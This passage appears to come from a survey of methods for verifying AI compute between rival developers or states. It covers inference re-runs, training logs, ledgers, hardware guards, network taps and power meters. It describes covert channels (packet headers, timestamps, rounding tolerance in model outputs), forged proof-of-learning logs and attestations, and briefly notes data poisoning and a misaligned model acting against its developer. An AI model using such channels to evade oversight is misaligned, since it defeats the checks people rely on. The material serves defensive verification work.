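A second version of DiFR compares the model's activations. The prover condenses the thousands of activations for each token into a short fingerprint, and the verifier does the same with its own. Comparing the fingerprints detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's usual pass mark, the same for every model, misses changes as small as compression. When they fitted the pass mark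 to each model, TOPLOC detected compression too, but DiFR's fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. Both kinds of fingerprint show that a set of activations matches a text, but not that the model chose the text.

DiFR requires access to the model's weights, so an outsider can use it on a closed model only in a protected setting. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Any tolerance also leaves some room for cheating, because the verifier has to accept any discrepancy small enough that it could be rounding error.

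### Matching every bit

Cankaya's June 2026 paper claims to remove the need for a tolerance when re-running inference. It argues that GPUs behave predictably once the verifier knows the exact weights, the type of GPU, the software versions, how the prover split the model between GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one extra number per step. A re-run should then match in every bit, and a prover could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

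In Cankaya's experiments, repeated runs under fixed conditions gave identical results, even on A100 GPUs rented from different companies. The exceptions were some compressed models whose kernels let parallel parts of the GPU add to a running total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya found no other real source of randomness and says this one has become rare in inference software.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. In one test, all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared matched a real GPU's. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method for auditors to re-run GPU work on an ordinary processor. The method exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work.

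The alternative is kernels that give the same result whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced the system's speed by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports little overhead for the kernels in its V4 model. Recording the batch size avoids this slowdown for the prover, but the verifier then has to imitate a GPU, which is slow. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough, but in the paper's most demanding case the figure is about 2,750, including the tenfold overhead of imitation.

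The imitation program handles only Nvidia GPUs and dense models, which use all their weights for every token, whereas most frontier models are mixtures of experts. Several mixture models gave identical results in repeated runs on real GPUs, so adding support for them may be mainly an engineering problem.

A reader of *A system overview* objected that exact replay requires every part of the software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that this was already normal for inference. The reader agreed but still argued that training was much harder.

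### Logging and spot-checking training

The best-known plan for checking training runs predates these results. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips save a snapshot of the weights in their memory at random moments and keep a hash of it. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they found, the developer would have to supply a transcript of the training run that produced the weights, including the data in order, the settings, and a series of saved weights called checkpoints. A computer cluster trusted by both sides would repeat a few stretches between checkpoints, then test whether the run obeyed the rules.

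Shavit uses the sampling formula to calculate how many chips to inspect, setting f to the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Suppose a run uses 1% of the chips for 30 days, and each of those chips saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Each then has a 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, chance of having saved at least one, so f is 0.95%, and inspecting 242 chips gives a 90% chance of catching the run.

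Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10²⁵ calculations anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would rise in proportion to the world's stock of chips.

Shavit left open how to tell a true transcript from a forged one. The closest existing method was proof-of-learning, which *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced mainly to help developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer logs the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and settings. The verifier repeats some of the training and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the logged weights. *Proof-of-Learning* tested several ways of forging a log and found none that took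 less computation than honest training, but it did not prove that no such way existed.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later showed that the method was unreliable by forging logs that passed under a range of settings, with a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. Fang and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the tolerance, because nobody could say precisely how much variation honest training produces. Nobody had proved, either, that constructing a false history from the finished weights takes at least as much computation as training. They concluded that a provably secure version would have to wait for a better theory of how training works.

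Shavit's problem is harder still, because a cheating developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run. Baker and colleagues therefore treat re-running as only half of the check. Re-running can show that the declared program produces the declared result, but the verifier also needs reason to believe that no other program would. For that they suggest extra rules, such as requiring the developer to process its training data in a verifiably random order.

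### Exact replay of training

Exact replay would also remove the tolerance from training checks. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get the same bits. Most deterministic software gives repeatable results only on the same kind of machine. Gensyn fixed the order of every addition, including those that combine results from different GPUs, so that a single consumer GPU or an Apple laptop can reproduce a step that ran on 48 H100s. It published the data, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint every hundred steps.

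Donaghy and colleagues report that training this way took about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, not counting the time spent hashing each step. With hashing, as in the actual run, it took nearly seven times as long. They also want many volunteers to share the work of checking every step, instead of relying on a sample, because a few altered pieces of training data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

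In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report a much lower overhead, with training taking at most 19% longer in tests on models with up to 2 billion weights. Their software signs a log entry for every update to the weights and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, on the developer's own GPUs. If each false update has a 1% chance of being checked, a developer that falsifies 300 updates has about a 95% chance of being caught.

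Liu and Sharma designed this scheme for researchers who want to show that their published results are honest. It relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's machine and signs the log. They assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which rival states probably wouldn't accept.

Other researchers doubt that exact replay suits commercial training. *OVIG* (2026) describes it as difficult to deploy in optimised systems, and instead compares the corrections that training makes to the weights, allowing differences within a set tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses exact replay for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), but the developer has to disclose the model's state to the auditor. A version that keeps the state private has yet to be developed.

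### What remains unshown at frontier scale

No published test has re-run training at close to the scale of the 20,000-chip run in the earlier example. Gensyn used 48 GPUs, and Liu and Sharma's largest test used two. DeepSeek's experience suggests that a frontier developer can make its own training repeatable, and Cankaya notes that such developers already prefer repeatability because it makes training more stable. But this doesn't show that a verifier could repeat the work on a different and much smaller cluster.

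The computing looks manageable. If each step of the 20,000-chip run took ten seconds, a verifier with 64 similar chips could repeat a step in about 52 minutes and 300 steps in about 11 days. Storage is harder, because the verifier picks the steps after the run and needs a checkpoint close to each one. The developer would therefore have to keep a large number of checkpoints until the audit, and Shavit expected each one to take terabytes.

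In the later stages of training, the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so the training data doesn't exist until the run produces it. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their data before a run begins, but could not see how to extend this to such training. A verifier would also have to repeat the model's attempts, its tool use and the grading of its work. The tests by Gensyn and by Liu and Sharma covered only pretraining.

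## Blockchains and public logs as a shared record

A hash commitment is useful only if everyone agrees on which hash the prover sent and when. If a developer sends one hash to its regulator and another to its rival, it could later show each a log that matches the hash they received, and neither would notice unless they compared hashes. A shared ledger prevents this by giving every party the same records in the same order.

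A blockchain is a ledger stored as identical copies on many computers, usually with different owners. Records go into batches called blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous block. If anyone alters an old record, its block no longer matches the hash in the next block, and anyone with a copy can see the mismatch. Ethereum, a public blockchain, also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules.

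On-chain attestation means posting a chip's attestation report, a zero-knowledge proof, or the hash of either to a blockchain, where a smart contract may check it and act on the result. The contract can't check an AI model's answer by running the model, because every computer in the network would have to repeat the work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternative, in which the parties post a commitment to the model and one of them later posts the result with a chip's signature or a proof that the contract can check with little computation.

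### From a prompt to a posted receipt

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a system from the company Eigen Labs that combines a ledger with re-computation:

1. A customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software version, the type of GPU and the seed for any random choices.
2. An operator, which has put down a deposit, runs the model with software that gives the same bits every time.
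3. The operator encrypts the request and the answer and posts them to a storage network called EigenDA. It adds a signed receipt with a hash of each.
4. For a fixed period, anyone who doubts the answer can demand a re-run.
5. If someone does, the system picks a committee from other participants who have put down deposits. Each member starts a TEE, which gets the decryption key only after it passes attestation, and runs the request again.
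6. The members vote on whether their answer matches the posted one exactly. Unless about two-thirds say it does, the operator loses money from its deposit.

The system re-runs only disputed answers and a few spot checks, so the running overhead is small. Alves and colleagues report that their repeatable software runs the main calculations at 95–98% of normal speed. In 10,000 test runs on H100s, every result matched. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so the committee needs the same type of GPU as the operator.

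The encryption protects prompts and answers, but committee members also need the model's weights to re-run anything. This is no obstacle for an open model, whereas a company like Anthropic would have to load its weights into TEEs on other people's machines.

Posting a hash costs little, but having a contract check a full attestation report can be expensive. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) tested on-chain checks for a service that processes transactions, not for an AI model. Each check took about 12.6 million gas, or 0.19 ether, and the paper recommended a new one every four hours. At that price and frequency, checking each of the 2,500 eight-GPU servers in the earlier training example would cost about 2,850 ether a day.

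Cheaper methods exist. Automata Network, which supplies software for these checks, says a full check uses about 4 million gas. It also offers a 300,000-gas alternative, in which a computer outside the chain checks the report and the contract verifies only a zero-knowledge proof that the check was done correctly. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design that also re-runs AI answers, reports a total cost of about $0.0032 for posting and checking on a cheaper network built on top of a main chain.

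### Products and proposals

Automata's checker is a working commercial service, but its customers are mostly blockchain projects that want to know what software a remote server is running. EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute is aimed more directly at AI. It collects attestations from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs and records them with a timestamp on the Hedera ledger. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) claims a 400,000-fold performance improvement over "conventional cryptographic methods" but doesn't name the method or the workload. It also describes the product both as launched and as due to launch in 2026. In a talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, EQTY Lab put the overhead at 10% of computing costs and said that its record leaves out the details of the model and the data, which a rival would most want to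 check.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for AI agents that do business with strangers. An agent can ask a validator to check its work, and the validator posts a score from 0 to 100. The standard leaves penalties to others, and CryptoSlate points out that it records validators' verdicts but doesn't establish whether the validators are honest.

Many customers of large AI services have no attestation to post. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers get attested answers from the models it serves. Using blockchains to enforce rules on how companies develop AI is even further off, and Allen and colleagues call it "technically premature".

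### Valid records and a broken promise

A ledger fixes the order of records and roughly when each one appeared. It also stops a prover from showing different histories to different people, and it can move money when a contract's conditions are met. Beyond that, its value as proof depends on the evidence put into it. Allen and colleagues list among their field's misconceptions the belief that recording AI work on a blockchain makes it trustworthy. A record that model X gave answer Z to question Y doesn't prove that X ever ran.

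Adding a chip's signature to the record helps only if the chip has not been compromised. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to a server forged an attestation report, and Automata's contract accepted it on a test network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The signature was valid, so the contract could not detect the forgery. The post, written by an employee of a blockchain company that uses TEEs, proposes that data-centre operators sign a statement that they control a given chip. That would reassure a cloud customer who trusts the operator, but in an AI agreement the operator is the prover, the party whose claims need checking.

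Omission is a simpler problem and doesn't require anyone to break a chip. Suppose Anthropic had used a ledger to support its six-week delay in pretraining. Every registered server could have posted a fresh attestation report every four hours, and every answer to a customer could have had a receipt, while the company trained its next model on rented chips that it never registered. The company would have broken its promise even though every record was true and on time. A verifier could detect the missing records only if it already knew how many there should be.

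### How web certificates avoid missing records

The system that protects web certificates partly addresses omission. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the bank's public key. An authority that made a mistake or was hacked could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal, and the bank might never find out. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to put certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request.

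These are append-only logs, meaning the operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without detection. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. It signs this hash as a snapshot. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. *Right to History* (2026) says the system now protects billions of certificates.

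Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack signed receipts from logs, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. AI developers could face similar pressure to log the models they sell if customers' software rejected answers from unlogged models. But a company could still use a secretly trained model internally, for example to speed up its own research, where no outside software could reject its answers.

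Someone also has to monitor the logs, because a dishonest operator could show different versions to different readers. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the system, finds that monitors have to exchange snapshots and check that each one extends the last. Chrome's checks would give strong guarantees if they covered every certificate, but only some copies of Chrome make them, and those check only a random portion.

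A log that a company keeps to itself is weaker than a public one. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI decisions and calls it local evidence rather than a transparency service, because it has no public service and no outside witnesses.

### Which ledger rivals would need

Between a public blockchain and a transparency log is the permissioned ledger, which only approved members can join.

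| | Public blockchain | Permissioned ledger | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds records | Anyone who pays | Approved members | The log's operator |
| Who can read them | Anyone | Members, within set limits | Usually anyone |
| What prevents conflicting versions | Agreement among many computers | Agreement among members | Readers who compare snapshots |
| Automatic payments | Yes | Possible | No |

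Nuclear inspectors have already tried permissioned ledgers. In March 2020, Finland's nuclear regulator, the Stimson Center in Washington and the University of New South Wales launched SLAFKA, a prototype ledger for tracking nuclear material. It could not be an open blockchain because where fuel is stored and when it travels are restricted information. A facility sees only the material it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator sees every transaction. Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021), in *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, tested a similar ledger in a scenario with two states and their national and international regulators.

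Finland's interest came partly from its plan to bury spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where inspectors can't go back to count it. A ledger can preserve the count for a century, but someone has to check it before the fuel is buried. AI chips raise the same difficulty, and a chip can also do different work every hour.

Two companies or two states that only want to stop each other from changing past records without detection could exchange signed hashes and keep each other's. A larger group of companies would do better with a transparency log, perhaps run by a regulator, that all of them monitor. A permissioned ledger makes sense if members also need to share some of the records' contents under strict access rules. With only two members, though, there is no majority to settle a dispute about whether a record arrived.

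On a public blockchain, neither rival can easily block an entry, and other countries can see the same record. But the record would also reveal a lot to competitors. EigenAI's receipts include the model and the type of GPU. Even if the prompts were encrypted, a competitor could count a developer's requests, see when a new model came into use, and perhaps notice when chips moved from serving customers to research. The entries are permanent, so encrypted prompts posted today would become readable if someone later broke the encryption. Posting one daily hash of the whole log would reveal almost nothing, but a smart contract could not then check each record as it came in.

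### Deposits and automatic penalties

The penalty was the least certain input in the earlier condition for deterring a cheat, because someone has to impose it. A smart contract removes most of that doubt because it holds a deposit in advance and takes the money when its conditions are met.

For a deposit, the condition is usually written as

c × α × S ≥ Δ,

where c is the chance of a check, α the share of the deposit lost after a breach, S the deposit, and Δ what the operator saves by cheating once. If the system checks 1% of answers and takes 20% of the deposit, S must be at least 500 times Δ.

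*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this deposit is slightly too small when the operator cheats repeatedly. Each penalty shrinks the deposit and therefore the next penalty, while the saving from cheating stays the same. If the operator has roughly a 95% chance of staying in the system from one day to the next, the deposit in this example has to be about 4% larger. The required deposit grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%.

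The paper also calculates that cheating would be profitable on three existing designs, with a gain of 5.4% to 8.2% of honest income on EigenAI. That is doubtful, because the paper assumes deposits of 1,000 to 10,000 times the operator's reward, while its own formula requires only about 130 times the reward to deter cheating on a system like EigenAI.

Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would close the gap, but then a single false alarm would ruin an honest operator. Automatic penalties also rule out the gradual steps that Baker and colleagues suggest, in which a verifier asks for an explanation before anyone pays.

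Between companies, deposits suit small, frequent temptations, such as serving customers a cheaper model than they paid for. The saving is easy to estimate, and re-running a sample will expose the substitution. A secret training run is a much bigger temptation. If it were worth $10 billion to a company that would keep the model even if caught, and the chance of detection were 25%, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion. That is more than the roughly $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. The contract would also need evidence of the run, and unregistered chips would not post any. If an employee or an inspector exposed the run, people would have to judge the evidence, and an American court or regulator can already do that without requiring companies to lock up billions in advance.

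A deposit would be even less effective between states. A large government can replace $40 billion by taxing or borrowing, and if it believes that a secret model would bring a decisive military lead, no plausible deposit would deter it. The two sides would also have to agree on who holds the money. A bank answers to the government of the country it is in, and so do the people who run a blockchain's computers. Transactions on a blockchain aren't always final, either. Alves and colleagues describe a last resort in which participants agree to split off a corrected version of the chain, and Washington and Beijing would each press for the version that returned its own deposit. The contract also couldn't force a state that had lost its deposit to make another.

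## Checking equipment that neither side fully trusts

Re-running a rival's work or recording what its computers send out requires installing a device that handles the prover's secrets and reports to the verifier. The prover has reason to fear that a device supplied by the verifier will leak weights, code or customers' data, while the verifier has reason to fear that one supplied by the prover will send false reports. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes the hardest case, in which each side is a government acting together with all its companies and has the best hackers in the world.

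Rival powers have trouble finding a neutral supplier that both trust. Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't solve this problem, because each depends on a manufacturer that answers to some government.

### Why nobody can prove that a chip is clean

An advanced chip has billions of transistors, and testers can see only how it responds to the inputs they try. Suppose only one 128-bit string triggers a hidden flaw. A tester who tried a billion strings a second would need about 10²² years to try every possible string.

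Inspectors could examine the chip's structure instead, but they might miss a hidden flaw. *A system overview* cites researchers who built one by changing only the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. The chip had no extra circuits and a normal layout, so the flaw was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Opening a chip is also likely to destroy it, so inspectors would have to study one chip and rely on another.

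*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify how chips are designed and made. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats it covers include compromised design blocks bought from other companies and chips swapped inside a finished package, neither of which a software update can fix.

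Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for three decades. *A system overview* reports that they have failed to build shared electronics more complex than extremely simple chips, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

### A guard on every AI chip

One response is to build a single device so openly and carefully that both sides accept it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose this in the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, has two parts:

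- The guarantee processor is a small chip with a public design that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it signs statements about them.
- The secure enclosure is a sealed case around both chips. If someone tampers with it, it wipes the secret keys, and it can also disable the AI chip for good.

Suppose an agreement limits the computing used in any training run. Each guarantee processor would count the calculations on its own chip, about 1.5 × 10²¹ in the earlier example of a 20,000-chip run. The processors would also encrypt the links between chips, which would let them identify the chips working together and add up their counts. The developer would then receive a signed certificate that the total was under the limit, and could show it to a rival without revealing the total.

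The same equipment could confirm roughly where a chip is, certify a safety test, or keep a model from running on unapproved chips. It couldn't show what people do with the results. A search for security flaws runs the same way on the processor whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out 25 design goals. The processor looks like the easier part, since open-source security chips already exist. The processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to double-check one of the GPU's 192 main computing units. Encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the H100's computing power.

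The enclosure is harder because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip without leaving a way in, and the chips have to keep working without repairs, since nobody should open it. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for this kind of protection, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They couldn't estimate what this would cost per device, which matters because a secret training run would need thousands of chips.

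To verify past work, the enclosure only has to reveal tampering, which is the standard Ansari proposes for treaties. A promise about future work needs stronger protection, because a state that has decided to break the agreement openly won't care whether its tampering is detected. The chip would have to disable itself before anyone could remove the guard.

### Agreeing on the guard's design

A flaw in the shared design would be in every device, and comparing finished chips with the blueprint would not reveal it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They describe three ways to reassure a rival. Experts from both sides could examine an existing design, or the two sides could create a new one together and make each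 other justify every choice. The third option is for each side to make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched.

The paired version comes closest to removing the need for a trusted chip, but it raises the overhead from, say, 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%. Both sides would also still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

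Inspectors would also watch the factories and test about one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be under 10%. Even if the sample included an altered device, inspectors would still have to detect the alteration, which is the original problem.

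The biggest objection to FlexHEGs may be how long they would take to deploy. Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. But they estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the guard into all the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in April 2025, unguarded chips would have remained useful for frontier work until sometime between early 2029 and early 2033.

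Adding the guard to existing machines would be faster. The most promising place for it is the network card, which already handles a server's traffic with the rest of the cluster and which a company other than Nvidia could replace. But an add-on is easier to separate from the AI chip, so it depends even more on the enclosure. The fastest option is software that relies on today's TEEs. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, think this may be secure enough for regulation within one country.

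Unlike equipment that monitors cables, FlexHEGs could measure work whose results never leave the building. They could also block a forbidden run before it starts. But in one version, a chip stops working unless it installs an approved update every few months, so whoever approves the updates could shut down a country's AI. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse and suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or leaving out enforcement.

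### Each side watches the other's device

*A system overview* recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Each side could instead rely on its own equipment and see everything the other side's equipment sends. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues apply this approach to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, using a design they call the Secure Gateway Device.

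The gateway is a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. It depends on an optical splitter, which in its most basic form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no software or circuits in which to hide anything, and inspectors from both sides can check it under a microscope.

Traffic leaving the data centre goes through two stages. The first removes places where the prover could hide a message. Each packet of data has a header with delivery details, some of which can take almost any value. The gateway overwrites those values with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

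If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides choose them together. Suppose the prover's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Each device sends a hash commitment to its number before either reveals its number. They compare the numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

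In the second stage, the verifier relies on a processor that hashes the contents of the packets in groups. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy of the processor's output, which the prover compares with hashes calculated from its own records to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. The hashes also pass through the prover's equipment, which evens out their timing, and another splitter lets the verifier check that this equipment hasn't changed them.

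This arrangement detects a leak or a false hash but does not prevent it. Each side can tell from its copy when the other's equipment has misbehaved. That is enough to deter a covert adversary, but not one willing to be caught in exchange for a single valuable secret.

Hashes can also reveal more than they should. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify the token by hashing every token in the model's vocabulary, around 200,000 of them, and looking for a match. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore hash at least ten tokens together, or a hundred packets.

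Researchers estimate that the prover for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even though the estimate deliberately assumes very wasteful storage. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but the complete device still has to be built and tested. Stock exchanges and armies already use similar taps, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at high speed.

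The gateway aims to stop the results of a secret workload from getting out unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the workload from running. The largest remaining gap is the model's own answers, which can carry hidden information if auditors who re-run them have to allow for rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close most of this gap, so the gateway's value depends heavily on whether provers can make their work exactly repeatable.

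A related paper, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, proposes measuring how much of a data centre's output the permitted computation fails to predict. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for the results of a secret computation. A verifier could then set a limit on unexplained information instead of requiring every bit to match.

### From captured traffic to a verdict

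A hash of the traffic is useful only if someone can later check what it stands for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checking data centres could become possible within a few years of serious effort, using simple single-purpose devices to collect evidence and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to examine it. *A system overview* describes a more detailed system along these lines. The tap records everything as it happens:

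1. A user's request enters a monitored group of chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes the packets in groups without knowing what they contain.
2. A splitter sends the same hashes to the prover and the verifier. Each side notes when they arrive. The tap doesn't add the time itself, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message.
3. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes an index of which hashes belong to which request or file.

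The audit can come much later, in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. It is the random re-run described earlier, with a separate computer for each side:

4. The verifier sends its random choice of hashes into the room over a one-way link, and the prover supplies the matching traffic and index entries.
5. Each side's own computer rebuilds the files from the traffic, checks them against the hashes and re-runs the job.
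6. Each computer then tests whether the job obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the prover's equipment passes the result to both sides, and the verifier's equipment checks that it arrives unchanged.

The recommended version has at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers and share as little hardware and software as possible, so that one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect them all. If a job passes, the room may release only the hashes it checked. If a job fails, the room can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

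Re-running a large model takes powerful GPUs, and nobody can prove that such chips haven't been tampered with. *A system overview* therefore proposes that each side put a small, simple computer in charge of an untrusted GPU. The small computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer the prover reported, then compares the GPU's output with that answer itself. A GPU that has been tampered with can't simply repeat the reported answer, because it never sees it.

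People still have to guard the equipment. Under the proposal, they would continuously monitor the perimeter, the tap's cables and everyone who enters the data centre, along with any unusual radio signals or sound from the servers. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the splitters, seals and sensors. The audit room needs the strictest protection, because it contains the verifier's devices and the prover's weights, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. It may need only three racks of equipment, so strict protection is more practical there than across a whole data centre.

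### What the system has to cost

Cankaya sets several requirements for such a system. It must fit existing AI hardware, use proven technology and take only weeks or months to install. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It must not make the data centre less secure. Automated checks should replace inspectors where possible, and adapting the system to new rules should require only software changes.

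For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, the cost limit would be $1 billion and the target $100 million. The gateway's estimated storage cost is well below the target, but guards, sensors, shielding and audit rooms would add to the cost. Cankaya argues that much higher costs would be reasonable if the alternative were a catastrophe, and that governments and companies are likely to accept the lower figures.

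Training is harder to fit within these limits than inference. A few hundred chips can answer users' requests as a self-contained group, with taps only on the cables that carry requests and answers. A large training run may need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on internal cables that carry far more data. In the online discussion of *A system overview*, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and testing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Until then, there would be no direct way to verify a promise not to train beyond a limit, which many proposed agreements include.

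### Who installs it, and what happens when the devices disagree

The draft does not settle who would install the equipment, or how each side could be sure that the other's technicians had done nothing else during the installation. How to supply power is also unresolved, since a power cable can carry signals as well as electricity. Cankaya also asks where the verifier should be, perhaps inside the data centre or in an office nearby, and how to protect the link that carries the hashes to it.

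If the computers in the audit room disagree, no output leaves the room and an investigation begins. This protects the prover's secrets, but a single faulty or dishonest computer can delay a verdict. Petrie and Aarne mention letting a majority of three guarantee processors decide, but a prover could hardly accept being outvoted on the release of its own secrets. The verifier can learn something even from a disagreement, so the draft calls for a limit on how many disagreements either side will tolerate. It leaves the limit and the form of the investigation to negotiators.

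Readers of the draft raised false alarms as their main concern. Under the draft's proposal, AI inspectors would decide whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose, which takes judgement, unlike checking whether the model is on an approved list. One reader argued that the inspectors' mistakes would lead verifiers to dismiss alarms, and that no investigation procedure could make up for an unreliable detector. The system is therefore more convincing for rules about which models may run than for rules about what people may do with them.

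Another reader asked about an AI system acting against its own developer, an adversary the draft leaves out. The threat of exposure deters a government that values its reputation and future agreements, but might not deter a badly aligned model.

A third asked whether the system would rule out training across several data centres, since the links between them carry huge amounts of data and are hard to guard. Cankaya replied that the verifier could sample those links at random, and that future sites would probably be large enough to make such training unnecessary.

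Cankaya asked the writer of *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account, to stress that the system is a proposal and that many parts need extensive work. He also agreed with a reader that the two sides would first need a reliable way to track chips, so that no data centre stays hidden.

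## Detecting computing that was never declared

Re-runs, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation reports can test only the work the prover submits, so a verifier could find every record accurate and still miss a secret training run.

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which provide 480,000 chip-hours a day, and its declared jobs account for 400,000 of those hours. The other 80,000 may be idle time and repairs, or a secret workload. They equal about 3,300 chips working around the clock, enough to finish the earlier training run of 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in under nine months. The gap alone doesn't prove that there was a secret workload, because honest data centres also have idle hours.

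Undeclared work could use spare capacity in a known data centre, or chips and buildings that the prover never reported. Electrical measurements could help detect work that uses spare capacity, but not work in a building that nobody has found.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every calculation takes energy, and a verifier could clamp its own meter to the supply cable without relying on the prover's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work such a meter could exclude. They divide a chip's energy use into three parts:

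energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

The verifier knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations, but has only a range for the energy each operation uses. On Nvidia's A100, that energy ran from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how precisely the chip represented numbers. Within a common 16-bit format, it still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. An honest job might therefore use twice as much energy as the verifier's lowest estimate, and the verifier can't tell from the meter whether the difference went into undeclared work.

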